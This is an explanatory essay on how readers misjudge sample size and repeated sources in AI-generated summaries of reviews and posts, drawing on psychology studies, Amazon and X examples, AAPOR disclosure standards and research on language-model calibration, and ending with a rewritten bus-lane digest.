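The hospital problem may understate how well people use sample size. It requires them to judge how much hundreds of daily percentages vary, whereas a reader usually has one sample to judge. Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *Intuitions About Sample Size* (1997) that people do much better when asked simply which sample gives the more accurate estimate.

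People also want more evidence when they know that a group varies. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (1983), Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked students to imagine exploring a remote island. When one sample of a new element conducted electricity, students expected nearly all of the element to do so. One obese islander didn't convince them that most islanders were obese, though their estimates rose when they imagined meeting 20 obese islanders. People know that neighbours disagree about traffic, so seeing "nine accounts" might make at least some readers cautious.

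People can also trust large samples too little. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports coin-flip experiments in which participants had a financial incentive to answer well. They overestimated how likely short sequences were to be balanced between heads and tails, but underestimated how likely large samples were to come out close to half heads. Someone who made both errors would see too little difference in reliability between a sample of nine people and a properly drawn poll of a thousand.

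### Ratings and the number of reviews

Shopping sites have printed sample sizes for years, usually in brackets beside the star rating. *Navigating by the stars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) examined how informative these ratings are and how shoppers use them. It compared average ratings for 1,272 products with test scores from *Consumer Reports*. CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university, reported the main result that, of two products, the one with the higher user rating did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

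Many of the averages came from too few ratings to be informative. But when shoppers judged a product's quality, they gave the average far more weight than the number of ratings, and they relied on the average almost as much when the sample was too small.

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson questioned whether objective performance was the right standard, according to de Langhe and colleagues' reply, *Star Wars* (2016). Shoppers may care about looks or comfort, which a laboratory test can miss. This is a fair objection to the 57% figure, but an average of a few ratings is also an unreliable guide to how much other buyers enjoy a product.

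Shoppers notice the number of reviews in some settings, but they may misunderstand what it means. In *The Love of Large Numbers* (2017), Derek Powell and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of phone cases, given only each case's average rating and number of reviews. People tended to prefer the case with more reviews, even when the other was statistically the better choice.

Suppose one case averages 3.1 stars from 150 reviews and another 3.4 stars from 25. The typical phone case gets about 3.7. Both averages are therefore poor, but the 150 reviews are stronger evidence that a case really is poor, while the 25 might include some unlucky ones. A simple way to allow for this is to add some imaginary reviews at the typical score to each product. With ten of them, the estimates are:

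(150 × 3.1 + 10 × 3.7) / 160 = 3.14

(25 × 3.4 + 10 × 3.7) / 35 = 3.49

The adjustment widens the less-reviewed case's lead from 0.3 stars to 0.35. If both cases had averaged 3.1, the less-reviewed one would still be the better choice, with an adjusted rating of 3.27 against 3.14. If both had averaged 4.3, the more-reviewed one would be better, at 4.26 against 4.13. More reviews make a score more convincing, whether it is good or bad. Powell and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian model with the same logic.

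In *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited*, Heck, Seiling and Bröder repeated the experiment with 244 people. One product in each pair had about 150 reviews and the other about 25. When both had the same average score, people chose the product with more reviews over 80% of the time, whether the score was good or bad.

The researchers then looked at pairs in which the Bayesian model favoured the less-reviewed product. When the averages differed by no more than 0.3 stars, people still chose the more-reviewed product 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% in the original research. This fell to 38.5% when the test included gaps of up to 1.8 stars. The number of reviews therefore mostly affects choices between products with similar ratings.

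Preferring a popular product can be rational. As Heck and colleagues point out, other buyers may know something you don't, and a product with many reviews has presumably sold well. But if a digest of posts about a bus lane says "based on 12,000 posts", readers may take the number as a sign that the opinion in the digest is popular, although it measures only how much the system read.

### Vivid cases and repeated voices

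A news story about public opinion often gives a statistic and then quotes a few people, whom communication researchers call exemplars. In *The Utility of Exemplars in Persuasive Communications* (1994), Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt varied the quotations in radio reports separately from the general statement about what the majority thought, so the two could disagree. The quotations strongly affected what listeners thought most people believed, while the general statement had almost no effect.

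Telling people that a case is unusual may not help much either. For *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed participants an interview with a supposed prison guard who was either humane or brutal. They told some participants that the guard was typical and others that he was not. Participants who saw the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than those who saw the brutal one, even when told that the guard they saw was atypical.

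This suggests a digest quoting one furious driver could mislead readers even if it adds "views may not be representative". But an interview is more absorbing than a line of text, so a digest may well have a smaller effect.

Hearing the same person several times can also make an opinion seem common. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, gave 177 students comments from an invented focus group of New Jersey homeowners. The comments supported preserving open space, and the students estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners agreed.

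| What students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 72% |

Two extra comments from the same man raised the estimate by 9 points, about three-fifths as much as two extra people did. The repetition shifted students' judgments of homeowners by 0.42 standard deviations, and the extra people shifted them by 0.83. Weaver and colleagues say that across their studies a repeated voice was 90% as influential as three separate ones. That figure seems to compare the final estimates (66 is 92% of 72) instead of the increases, so it overstates the effect of repetition.

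The pattern was the same among the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people's opinions they had read, so confusion about who had spoken doesn't explain the result. The researchers think that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people mistake this feeling for evidence that many others hold it.

People who know a group's views are less misled by repetition, but perhaps not for long. In another of their experiments, one person's repeated comments raised estimated support within a fictitious Belgian party from 43% to 63%, but had no such effect on estimates for the Republican Party, whose views American students already knew. Princeton students likewise discounted a fellow student's repeated calls for professional schools, which most students there opposed. But when they read an unrelated article for about five minutes before answering, the repetition did raise their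 estimates. The delay is much longer for a councillor who reads the digest at breakfast and discusses it at lunch.

Several articles that cite the same expert can be just as persuasive as several that cite different experts. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran five experiments with 240 people each. In one, participants read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read one article on each side. Others read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, and the optimistic articles cited either four different experts or the same expert.

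Participants' agreement that the economy would improve rose 15 points on a 100-point scale (0.74 standard deviations) when four experts were cited, and 13 points (0.61 standard deviations) when one expert was cited four times. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Most participants could pick out the names they had seen, so they hadn't simply overlooked the repetition.

Using student essays instead of news articles gave a similar result. In another version, half of the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources were more believable than articles that shared one. Even these people became 14 points more confident after reading four articles citing the same expert, compared with 20 points when the articles cited four experts. The comparison included too few people to rule out that they had partly discounted the shared source.

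People were much better at telling independent sources from repeated ones when the claim was that students had seen a bear at their school than when it was an economic forecast. Four witnesses raised belief in the bear claim by 23 points, but four articles citing one witness raised it by only 4. Readers can easily see that more articles quoting the same witness don't add witnesses. "The city is angry" is probably closer to the economic forecasts, because readers can't picture observing a whole city's opinion.

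These experiments used only four repetitions, but in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten social media posts that supported genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, it made little difference whether the posts cited different experts or the same one. With more posts, people's confidence kept rising if the experts were new but levelled off if the same expert reappeared. A second experiment, with posts that opposed the crops, had the same result.

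Readers can therefore learn to discount a repeated source, but the posts in that experiment named the expert every time. A digest that turns five rewrites of one story into "widespread backlash" hides the repetition. Explaining how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions may also help. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"*, Connor Desai's earlier research found that the illusion shrinks when people learn this.

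### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Publishers may worry that stating a summary's limits will make readers stop trusting it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on topics such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

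In earlier research, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues followed this up during the pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (2021). In their first study, with 10,519 people in several countries, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in a COVID-19 statistic but not in its source. In their later studies, verbal statements of uncertainty could lower trust in both, depending on the wording.

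One possible reason is that readers see a range as the result of careful work, but "this could be higher or lower" sounds like an excuse and doesn't tell them how large the uncertainty is. But these figures were mostly the kind that official statisticians publish, with fairly modest uncertainty. A digest that gives an interval of 45% to 94% might lose more trust, which would be appropriate because readers should put less faith in a number from nine people.

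Words for uncertainty are also hard to interpret. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines each of its probability terms as a numerical range, such as at least 90% for "very likely". *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, reports a test of how people in 24 countries understood these terms. People took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside each term brought their interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped them tell the terms apart.

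Adding a number would probably also help with words such as "many", which readers interpret in very different ways. "Many residents (about 40%)" leaves much less to guess, even for people who never open the page of definitions. However, some people in Budescu's research still misread the words when the numbers were next to them.

Very few studies have directly tested AI summaries of reviews or comments. The Weibo study found that summaries had no significant effect on later posts, but it compared hashtags with and without summaries, not different counts, warnings or displays. A simple experiment would show people the bus-lane sentence alone, with "9 accounts", or with "900 accounts", and ask them what share of the city's residents they think object. Until someone runs it, advice about AI summaries has to rely on evidence from ratings, news stories and official statistics.

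### What this implies for each format

A raw count, such as "based on 9 accounts", gives cautious readers a reason to doubt the claim. Large counts work less well, since the phone-case experiments suggest that people treat them as a recommendation. The count should also be of people rather than posts. If a summary says "based on 14 posts", readers can't see when posts share an author, and they may make the mistake Weaver and colleagues observed, of taking one person's repeated opinion for the opinion of several people.

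"Seven of the nine accounts object" is better because it also shows how the accounts split. The urn problem suggests that many readers will still remember the 78% and forget that there were nine accounts. They may forget both numbers if the next sentence quotes a furious driver.

With an interval, readers don't have to work out the uncertainty from the sample size themselves. Even a reader who has never thought about sample size can see that "between 45% and 94%" includes values below half, and the trust experiments suggest that giving a range reduces trust in the publisher only slightly. But the interval reflects only chance variation, so it suits a poll better than nine self-selected accounts, where readers would probably take it as a range for the whole city.

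A verbal warning can cover what the interval leaves out, since there is often no number for how much angrier posters are than other residents. There is little evidence that vague warnings help. People generalized from the prison guard despite a plain statement that he was atypical, and vague admissions of uncertainty were the most likely to reduce trust. A specific warning, such as "these are people who chose to post, and residents who like the lanes may be less likely to", at least gives readers a reason to adjust their estimate and a direction for the adjustment.

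## What a summary should tell its readers

Some companies already publish the number of people behind a claim, though rarely in the claim itself. Amazon launched AI-written review highlights in the United States in August 2023. Each is a short paragraph about the features and opinions that come up often in a product's written reviews, using only reviews from verified purchases. Search Engine Land reported that a line under the paragraph described it as "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews". The line didn't include the number of reviews.

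Amazon shoppers can tap a button for an attribute such as "ease of use" to see the number of positive and negative mentions, along with some representative reviews (Amazon, 2023). If the "lid" button for a kettle shows 30 positive mentions and 10 negative ones, a shopper knows that a quarter of the mentions are complaints.

Apple's App Store summaries give readers less information. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* describes a short paragraph, refreshed at least once a week, for apps with "enough reviews". Apple doesn't state how many are enough. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, published a minimum when it added summaries to its own app store. Shopify's *App review summaries* (2023) required at least 100 reviews and a rating of at least 4.0. Under that rule, an app rated below 4.0 gets no summary even if it has 5,000 reviews, so people browsing the store see summaries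 only of apps that most reviewers like.

X publishes news stories that its chatbot, Grok, writes from users' posts. X's developer documentation includes a November 2025 story about Nebius Group, whose shares had just fallen 30%. The story reports that "X users see the dip as a buying opportunity." The data behind it list ten posts, don't show whether Grok read any others, and include a general warning that Grok can make mistakes. Elon Musk has said Grok sometimes analyses "tens of thousands of X posts" for one story, according to The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos*. "X users" could therefore mean ten people or many thousands.

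The one-line teaser for the same story goes further by changing "X users" to "investors", with "analysts and investors" calling the fall a golden chance to buy. People who already own a falling share also have an obvious reason to post that it is cheap.

X has since made this kind of summary available on request. *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 X gave its Grok Bots the ability to search posts, track feedback on a product and send weekly roundups. Unlike someone reading a published story, a marketing manager who reads "customers dislike the update" in a roundup can ask the bot how many customers, but the manager has to think of asking.

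### Four complaints about a board game

In late 2023, Bloomberg looked at dozens of Amazon's review highlights and found that some gave a few complaints far too much prominence (*Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales*, The Star). For example, the board game Brass Birmingham averaged 4.7 stars from more than 500 ratings, but the last of the three sentences in its summary was about some customers' "mixed opinions on ease of use". Bloomberg found only four reviews that could be read as criticizing the game's ease of use.

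The four complaints are less than 1% of the 500 ratings, but it is a little unfair to judge Amazon by that percentage. Since 2019 its customers have been able to leave a star rating without writing anything, and those who do so express no view on ease of use. Suppose that 100 of the 500 people wrote a review and that ten of those reviews mentioned ease of use. The four complaints would then be 0.8% of the ratings, 4% of the written reviews and 40% of the reviews that mention ease of use. By the last measure, "mixed opinions on ease of use" is a fair description.

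A shopper can't tell which of these percentages the sentence reflects. "Four reviewers found the game hard to use" would be accurate whichever one Amazon meant, and nobody would mistake it for a common complaint. Amazon's sentence also makes up about a third of the summary, so a shopper might assume that the problem is about a third of what customers talk about.

Other products in Bloomberg's report had similar problems:

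| Product | Ratings | Customers with the complaint | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls that smell | More than 4,300 | 7 | Yes |
| Mason jars with rusting lids | More than 3,000 | 16 | Yes |
| Backpack with cheap straps | 21,315 | More than 900 | No |

As a share of ratings, the complaint about the backpack was about 25 times as common as the one about the tennis balls, but only the complaint about the tennis balls appeared in a summary. So shoppers couldn't tell how common a complaint was from whether a summary mentioned it.

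Amazon replied that the highlights helped customers find products and increased sellers' sales, and that it had heard very few concerns. Even if both claims are true, higher sales don't show that the summaries are accurate, and shoppers are unlikely to complain about an error they can't see.

Amazon has since extended the feature to the UK, India, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, and later to all customers in Canada. The mention counts that Amazon described in December 2023 don't seem to be a response to the criticism, since Bloomberg's reporters had already found the seven complaints about smell by tapping a button. eComEngine (2023), a company that sells review software to Amazon sellers, writes that Amazon requires a minimum number of reviews and several customers with the same opinion before a highlight appears. It doesn't give either number, so four critics of a board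 game might well count as several.

### What pollsters have to disclose

Pollsters have dealt with this problem for much longer. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) is the main professional body for US pollsters. Its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which members updated in June 2026, forbids them to knowingly imply more confidence in their findings than the data and method justify. It also lists what they must disclose when they publish results.

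The code covers content analysis as well as polls. Content analysis means sorting existing texts into categories and counting them, which is close to what a sentiment summary does. The code's examples of what a researcher might study include blog posts and a politician's social media feed. To apply the list to the bus lanes, suppose the digest's system searched one public forum for posts from 2 to 8 March and read the 14 with the most replies.

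| What AAPOR asks for | What the digest would disclose |
|---|---|
| Population and unit of analysis | Forum posts about the bus lanes, counted by post and by account |
| Source and dates | One city forum, 2 to 8 March |
| Rule for including items | The 14 posts with the most replies, out of 340 |
| Scheme for sorting them | The instruction to the language model, or an admission that there was no scheme |
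| Quality checks | Whether anyone looked for bots or people with several accounts |
| Use of AI | What the model did, and whether a person checked its work |
| Precision | No margin of error, because the posts aren't a random sample |

The last row excludes a margin of error, even though including one would seem more honest. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains that the usual margin applies only when everyone in the population had a known chance of being in the sample. Nobody knows what chance a given resident had of writing one of the 14 posts, so the digest should not print the interval of 45% to 94%, which treated the nine accounts as a random sample.

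AAPOR allows other measures of precision for samples that aren't random, provided that researchers describe the statistical model behind them and how they checked its assumptions. Earlier guidance, AAPOR (2016), includes suggested wording. In one example, researchers state that the precision depends on weighting having removed any bias, then either cite a study that tested this or write "No analysis was conducted to validate that assertion." Researchers may also give no measure of precision, but the current code then requires them to state that the sample wasn't random and explain how this may affect the conclusions.

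A news app could reasonably object that the twelve items in AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) are too many for a one-line digest. The code is voluntary and meant for research reports, and an app's developers may not think of themselves as opinion researchers. Still, most of the items take only a few words, and the software already has the information. Under the code, researchers should also make a reasonable effort to spare readers from following several links to find these details. Amazon's counts are only one tap away, but each attribute needs its own tap, so a shopper checking a whole paragraph may need five or six.

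### What the law and AI developers require

In the United Kingdom, some of these summaries now come under consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and also bans traders from publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, explains that this term covers anything derived from reviews, including ratings, review counts and "overall summaries".

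The guidance mentions AI-generated summaries in a passage on dealing with fake reviews. If a shop discovers that a kettle's seller bought 30 positive reviews, the shop has to remove them and correct any summary they influenced. The CMA also warns that old reviews can mislead people if the product has changed since. Giving the dates of the reviews in a summary would help prevent this.

It is less clear whether the law covers a summary that makes a rare complaint sound common. The CMA says that publishing reviews can be misleading if a trader leaves out important information, makes it hard to see or highlights something in the wrong way, for example by highlighting positive reviews that don't reflect what reviewers report overall. The board-game summary did something similar with negative reviews, so the maker of a UK product summarized that way could argue that the summary was misleading.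 But none of the guidance's examples involves small numbers, and a retailer could reply that readers could see the count with one tap.

The bus-lane digest is almost certainly outside this law, which covers reviews that bear on decisions about products and traders, because residents aren't deciding whether to buy anything.

AI developers' own guidelines apply more widely but are less specific. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, asks them to express uncertainty when it would affect what a user does. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for calibrated confidence, no more and no less than the evidence supports. A councillor may vote differently after reading the digest, so both documents seem to count against the claim "Residents are furious".

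These guidelines can't do much on their own, because a model can't disclose numbers it never received and the publisher can cut the model's caveats to fit the screen. The publisher decides what goes into the model and what readers see, so it has to take most of the responsibility for disclosure.

### The case for disclosure

The argument for giving readers these details depends on three claims: readers take a summary as a statement about the public, the evidence often can't support such a statement, and disclosure brings readers' beliefs closer to what the evidence supports with little effort from the publisher. If all three are true, a publisher who omits the numbers leaves readers with a false belief it could easily have prevented.

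The experiments on generic statements support the claim about readers, since people who read that a group does something tend to assume that nearly all of it does. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI digests, and some readers surely know that forum posts aren't a poll. But those readers lose nothing from seeing the sample size, and a councillor who took "residents" to mean nearly all residents could learn a lot from it.

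The claim about evidence is true of most summaries of social media posts, but not of a full count of the responses to a consultation. Stating the number of responses is still useful in a full count, because "68% of the 6,000 responses" keeps readers from taking 68% as the figure for the whole city.

The most doubtful claim is that disclosure helps and has little downside. Shoppers give a product's average rating far more weight than the number of ratings behind it, so many people may skip over "nine accounts" as well. That is a good reason not to expect too much from disclosure. But the number is worth printing even if it influences only some readers. A journalist about to repeat the digest's claim, or a council officer preparing a briefing, can use it to decide whether the claim is worth repeating.

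Disclosing the sample size also affects the publisher. An editor who has to print "nine accounts" beside "Residents are furious" will probably notice that nine accounts are too few to support the claim, and may rewrite the sentence or drop the story. This would protect even readers who never look at numbers.

Readers tend to treat a large count as a recommendation, so the publisher should also state who the people are and how they came to be counted, as in "300 people who posted on a drivers' forum". A publisher that prints only the largest number it has, such as the number of posts its software scanned, probably makes this tendency worse.

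A headline can give the sample size without taking more space. "Residents are furious about the new bus lanes" takes 45 characters, and "Seven forum accounts object to new bus lanes" takes 44. The second headline is duller, and I suspect publishers care more about that than about length, since a furious city attracts more readers than seven forum accounts do. The publisher does lose those readers, but only because the headline no longer exaggerates.

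A summary can list themes without giving the share of posts that mention each one, but its wording then shouldn't imply a share. "Posts mention parking, deliveries and wheelchair access" works reasonably well. Changing "Posts mention" to "Residents are worried about" would turn the list of topics into a claim about what residents feel.

Very small counts can also expose people. If a company's summary of a staff survey reports that one of the four people in the finance team distrusts the manager, the manager may well work out who it was. In its code, AAPOR forbids researchers to publish details that could identify participants without their permission, and since June 2026 it has told them to consider what someone could find out with readily available AI tools. A publisher can write "fewer than five people" or combine several small groups. Readers still learn that the number is small, which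 is what they most need to know.

### Alternatives to printing a count

A publisher could avoid some of these problems by claiming less. "Some forum users object to the bus lanes" is only about forum users, and the 14 posts are enough to support it. Every summary of posts should limit its claims this way, since it takes no extra effort. But readers still have to guess how many people "some" refers to, and they will probably guess too high.

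Another option is to require a minimum number of people before publishing anything. Apple and Shopify do this, but their minimums apply to an app's total number of reviews, not to each claim in the summary. A minimum on total reviews wouldn't have helped with the board game, which had more than 500 ratings, or the tennis balls, which had more than 4,300. The minimum would have to apply to the number of people behind each claim, such as the four who found the game hard to use or the seven who noticed a smell.

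Requiring a minimum number of reports for each claim could hide rare dangers. If four buyers report that a kettle's handle caught fire, other shoppers should hear about it, even if 4,000 buyers had no trouble. A sensible rule would apply the minimum to claims about what people in general think and exempt reports of danger or of serious harm to a few people. A minimum also doesn't address selection bias, since a digest based on 900 forum accounts would pass almost any threshold.

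Links to the original posts let readers check a summary. They are most useful for catching invented or misread opinions, such as a sarcastic post that the software took for praise. They are less useful for judging how common a view is, because a publisher writing about what "X users" think could find ten posts to support almost any claim. Links can also send thousands of strangers to one person's complaint.

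A good poll is the best evidence of what residents think. If one exists, the digest should lead with it and use the posts to illustrate people's reasons. The publisher has to check that the poll asked about the same lanes, covered the same city and was recent enough, since a poll taken before the lanes opened measured expectations. Most local disputes will have no poll, and the digest should then make no claim about what share of residents object.

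### The bus-lane digest, rewritten

The headline could be:

> Seven forum accounts object to new bus lanes

"Seven" refers to the accounts that object, not to their 11 posts. The headline leaves out "of nine" because readers might then work out a percentage, and 78% sounds like a strong majority. Seven is plainly a small number for a city. "Forum" tells readers where the opinions came from. "Accounts" is clumsier than "people" or "residents", but the system can't tell whether one person runs two of them or whether their owners live in the city. "Object" covers both mild and furious opponents. "New" distinguishes these lanes from any the city already had.

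An editor might look at this headline and decide that seven forum accounts aren't news. That would often be the right decision.

Below the headline, there is room for a longer sentence:

> Seven of the nine forum accounts in this summary object to the new bus lanes, citing parking, deliveries or wheelchair access. Residents who like the lanes may be less likely to post.

"Of the nine" is included so that readers know two accounts didn't object, and because the rest of the sentence discourages them from applying the proportion to the city. "In this summary" limits the claim to the accounts the system read. The sentence doesn't give the share of accounts that raised each of the three topics, and "or" avoids suggesting that every account raised all of them. "Wheelchair access" identifies the problem without describing the person who reported it, whom neighbours might recognise if the summary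 mentioned the pharmacy. The final clause is there because the posts may overstate opposition. It uses "may" because nobody has measured how much likelier objectors are to post.

Readers who want more could open a note:

> This summary covers 14 public posts by nine accounts on one city forum, from 2 to 8 March. Our search found 340 posts about the lanes. An AI model read the 14 with the most replies, which may be more heated than the rest, and wrote this summary. No editor checked it. Eleven of the 14 posts object to the lanes. Some accounts may not belong to city residents. This is not a poll and can't show what share of residents object. You can see all 340 posts or report a mistake.

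The note gives the number of both posts and accounts so readers can see that some people posted more than once. It includes the 340 and the selection rule because a reader who knew only about the 14 might assume there were no others. It includes "No editor checked it," even though that may embarrass the publisher, because AAPOR asks researchers to disclose whether a person validated an AI system's work, and readers can't judge that from the text. It gives no margin of error, for the reasons AAPOR gives.

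The note doesn't mention that the city has 200,000 adults, because that would wrongly suggest that the sample is weak just because it is a tiny fraction of the city. The link goes to all 340 posts instead of the chosen 14, so that readers can see what the software skipped and nobody's post gets singled out.

If the council later commissions a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults and 41% object, the headline should become "41% of residents object to bus lanes, poll finds". The word "residents" would then be accurate, and the note could give a margin of error of about three points.

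## Calibrated claims about what most people think

Without a good poll, a publisher can't know whether most residents object to a city's bus lanes and can only say how likely it is. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often claims turn out to be true. If a news app publishes 100 such claims about different plans in different cities, each with 80% confidence, about 80 should be true.

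A claim has to be true of the group it names. The posts the app read can make it almost certain that most of the nine accounts object, while providing very little information about the city's 200,000 adults. If the app checked its claims about residents against those posts, it would look well calibrated even if the claims were wrong.

Calibration alone does not make a claim useful. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not indicate which answers are right.

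Suppose that 60 of the app's 100 claims are true. One version of the app gives all 100 claims 60% confidence. Another gives 90% to 60 claims, of which 54 are true, and 15% to the other 40, of which six are true. Both versions are calibrated, but only the second helps a councillor decide which claims to act on. A digest that uses "some residents may have concerns" for every plan is like the version that gives every claim 60%.

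Researchers often measure this kind of usefulness with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim is given higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The app that always gives 60% scores 0.5, and the other app scores 0.88.

A publisher can reduce errors by dropping the claims it is least sure of, but it may also lose many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71, which is typical of published results. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

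### How likely it is that most residents object

The probability that most residents object depends both on the posts and on what you believed before seeing them, so the Wilson interval can't give it. A common starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every share of objectors from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

If the nine accounts belong to a random sample of residents, the probability of a majority is then the same as the chance of getting seven or fewer heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. That is 968/1,024, or about 95%. (The Wilson interval still includes 50% because it leaves out only about 2.5% at each end, and here the chance that objectors are not a majority is 5.5%.)

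If objectors are three times as likely to post as other people, 75% of the people who post in an evenly divided city would be objectors. The question is then whether the true share of objectors among people who post is above 75%. Replacing the fair coin with one that lands heads 75% of the time gives an answer of about 47%.

The software may also have misread a post. If one of the seven objectors was being sarcastic and actually likes the lanes, only six of the nine object:

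| Accounts that object | Random sample | Objectors three times as likely to post |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 95% | 47% |
| 6 of 9 | 83% | 22% |

One misread post and a plausible difference in posting rates therefore reduce the probability of a majority from 95% to 22%.

The 47% figure comes from applying the uniform prior to people who post. Applying it to all the city's adults instead gives about 60%, because you would then start out expecting more objectors among the posts. Both figures are far below 95%.

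Nobody knows the real ratio of posting rates, so the publisher has to allow for several possibilities. If it thinks there is an even chance that objectors are just as likely to post as others or three times as likely, it should average the results for those two cases, 95% and 47%, and state 71%.

Reading more posts reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it makes the result depend more on how often objectors post compared with other people. If 700 of 900 accounts object, the probability that most people object is about 97% if objectors are three times as likely to post, and about 5% if they are four times as likely. With seven of nine accounts, the same change only lowers the probability from 47% to 32%. A publisher that has sampled 900 accounts but doesn't know the posting rates can't honestly claim either 97% or 5%.

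### The cost of saying 95%

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose the right probability for "most residents object" is 47%, but the publisher says 95%. Its expected score is:

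0.47 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.53 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.48

If the AI system assigns the claim a 47% probability, its expected score is 0.25. Almost all of the extra penalty for stating the claim confidently comes from the 53% of cases in which it is false.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, explain that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Exaggerating doesn't pay, and neither does hedging. The score also rewards usefulness. Of the two calibrated versions of the app, the one that always says 60% scores 0.24, and the one that says 90% or 15% scores 0.105.

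A publisher that honestly estimates a 47% chance that most people object will score hardly better than one that always says 50%, because the posts contain almost no information about whether objectors are a majority. The publisher would do better to make a claim about the accounts that wrote the posts.

### What a model's own confidence covers

If a designer asks a language model how confident it is in its summary, the answer cannot account for the 326 posts the model never received, or for the residents who never posted, unless someone supplies that information. At best, the answer would help identify posts the model may have misread, since a model may be able to detect its own uncertainty about whether a post is sarcastic.

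Models' stated confidence is uneven even on questions with known answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. The best two had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The worst scored 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence.

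Some of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. The best-calibrated models rated their answers to these as guesses, with slightly less confidence than their accuracy warranted. This is encouraging for questions like what silent residents think, provided the model treats them as unknowable.

Models can be much worse calibrated on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), whereas answering 10% every time would have scored 0.09. The model chose the problems, so the list probably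 favoured those it had overrated. Its AUC was 0.71, so its stated chances still helped somewhat in picking promising problems.

A model may also be more confident in a summary because it wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. Asking a model to rate its own summary is therefore a poor check, although presenting the summary as someone else's may help.

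*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a model's underlying belief, which the researchers inferred from many of its responses. For the best models, the stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. So a capable model can often report what it believes, but a belief based on nine self-selected accounts can still be wrong about the city.

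Running a model several times and counting how often it gives the same answer has a similar limit. If ten runs all produce "residents are furious", that may show only that the model tends to write that sentence. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that simulated groups agreed more than human groups did. On a disguised version of a well-known puzzle, the simulated groups agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers.

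### Confidence in words, and what readers make of it

Most summaries express confidence in words such as "probably" instead of percentages. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use such words as people do. The researchers compiled the numbers people assign to 115 expressions, then used them to score models' answers. These scores often helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on a set of school maths problems they did worse than chance.

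Readers could still understand a model that used words like "probably" in its own way, as long as it used them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence from how often the model's other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. The confidence behind a given word was fairly stable within one set of questions but less so across sets, and different words often went with similar levels of confidence. A reader who had learned what "probably" meant in a model's product summaries might therefore misread the word in its digest about bus lanes.

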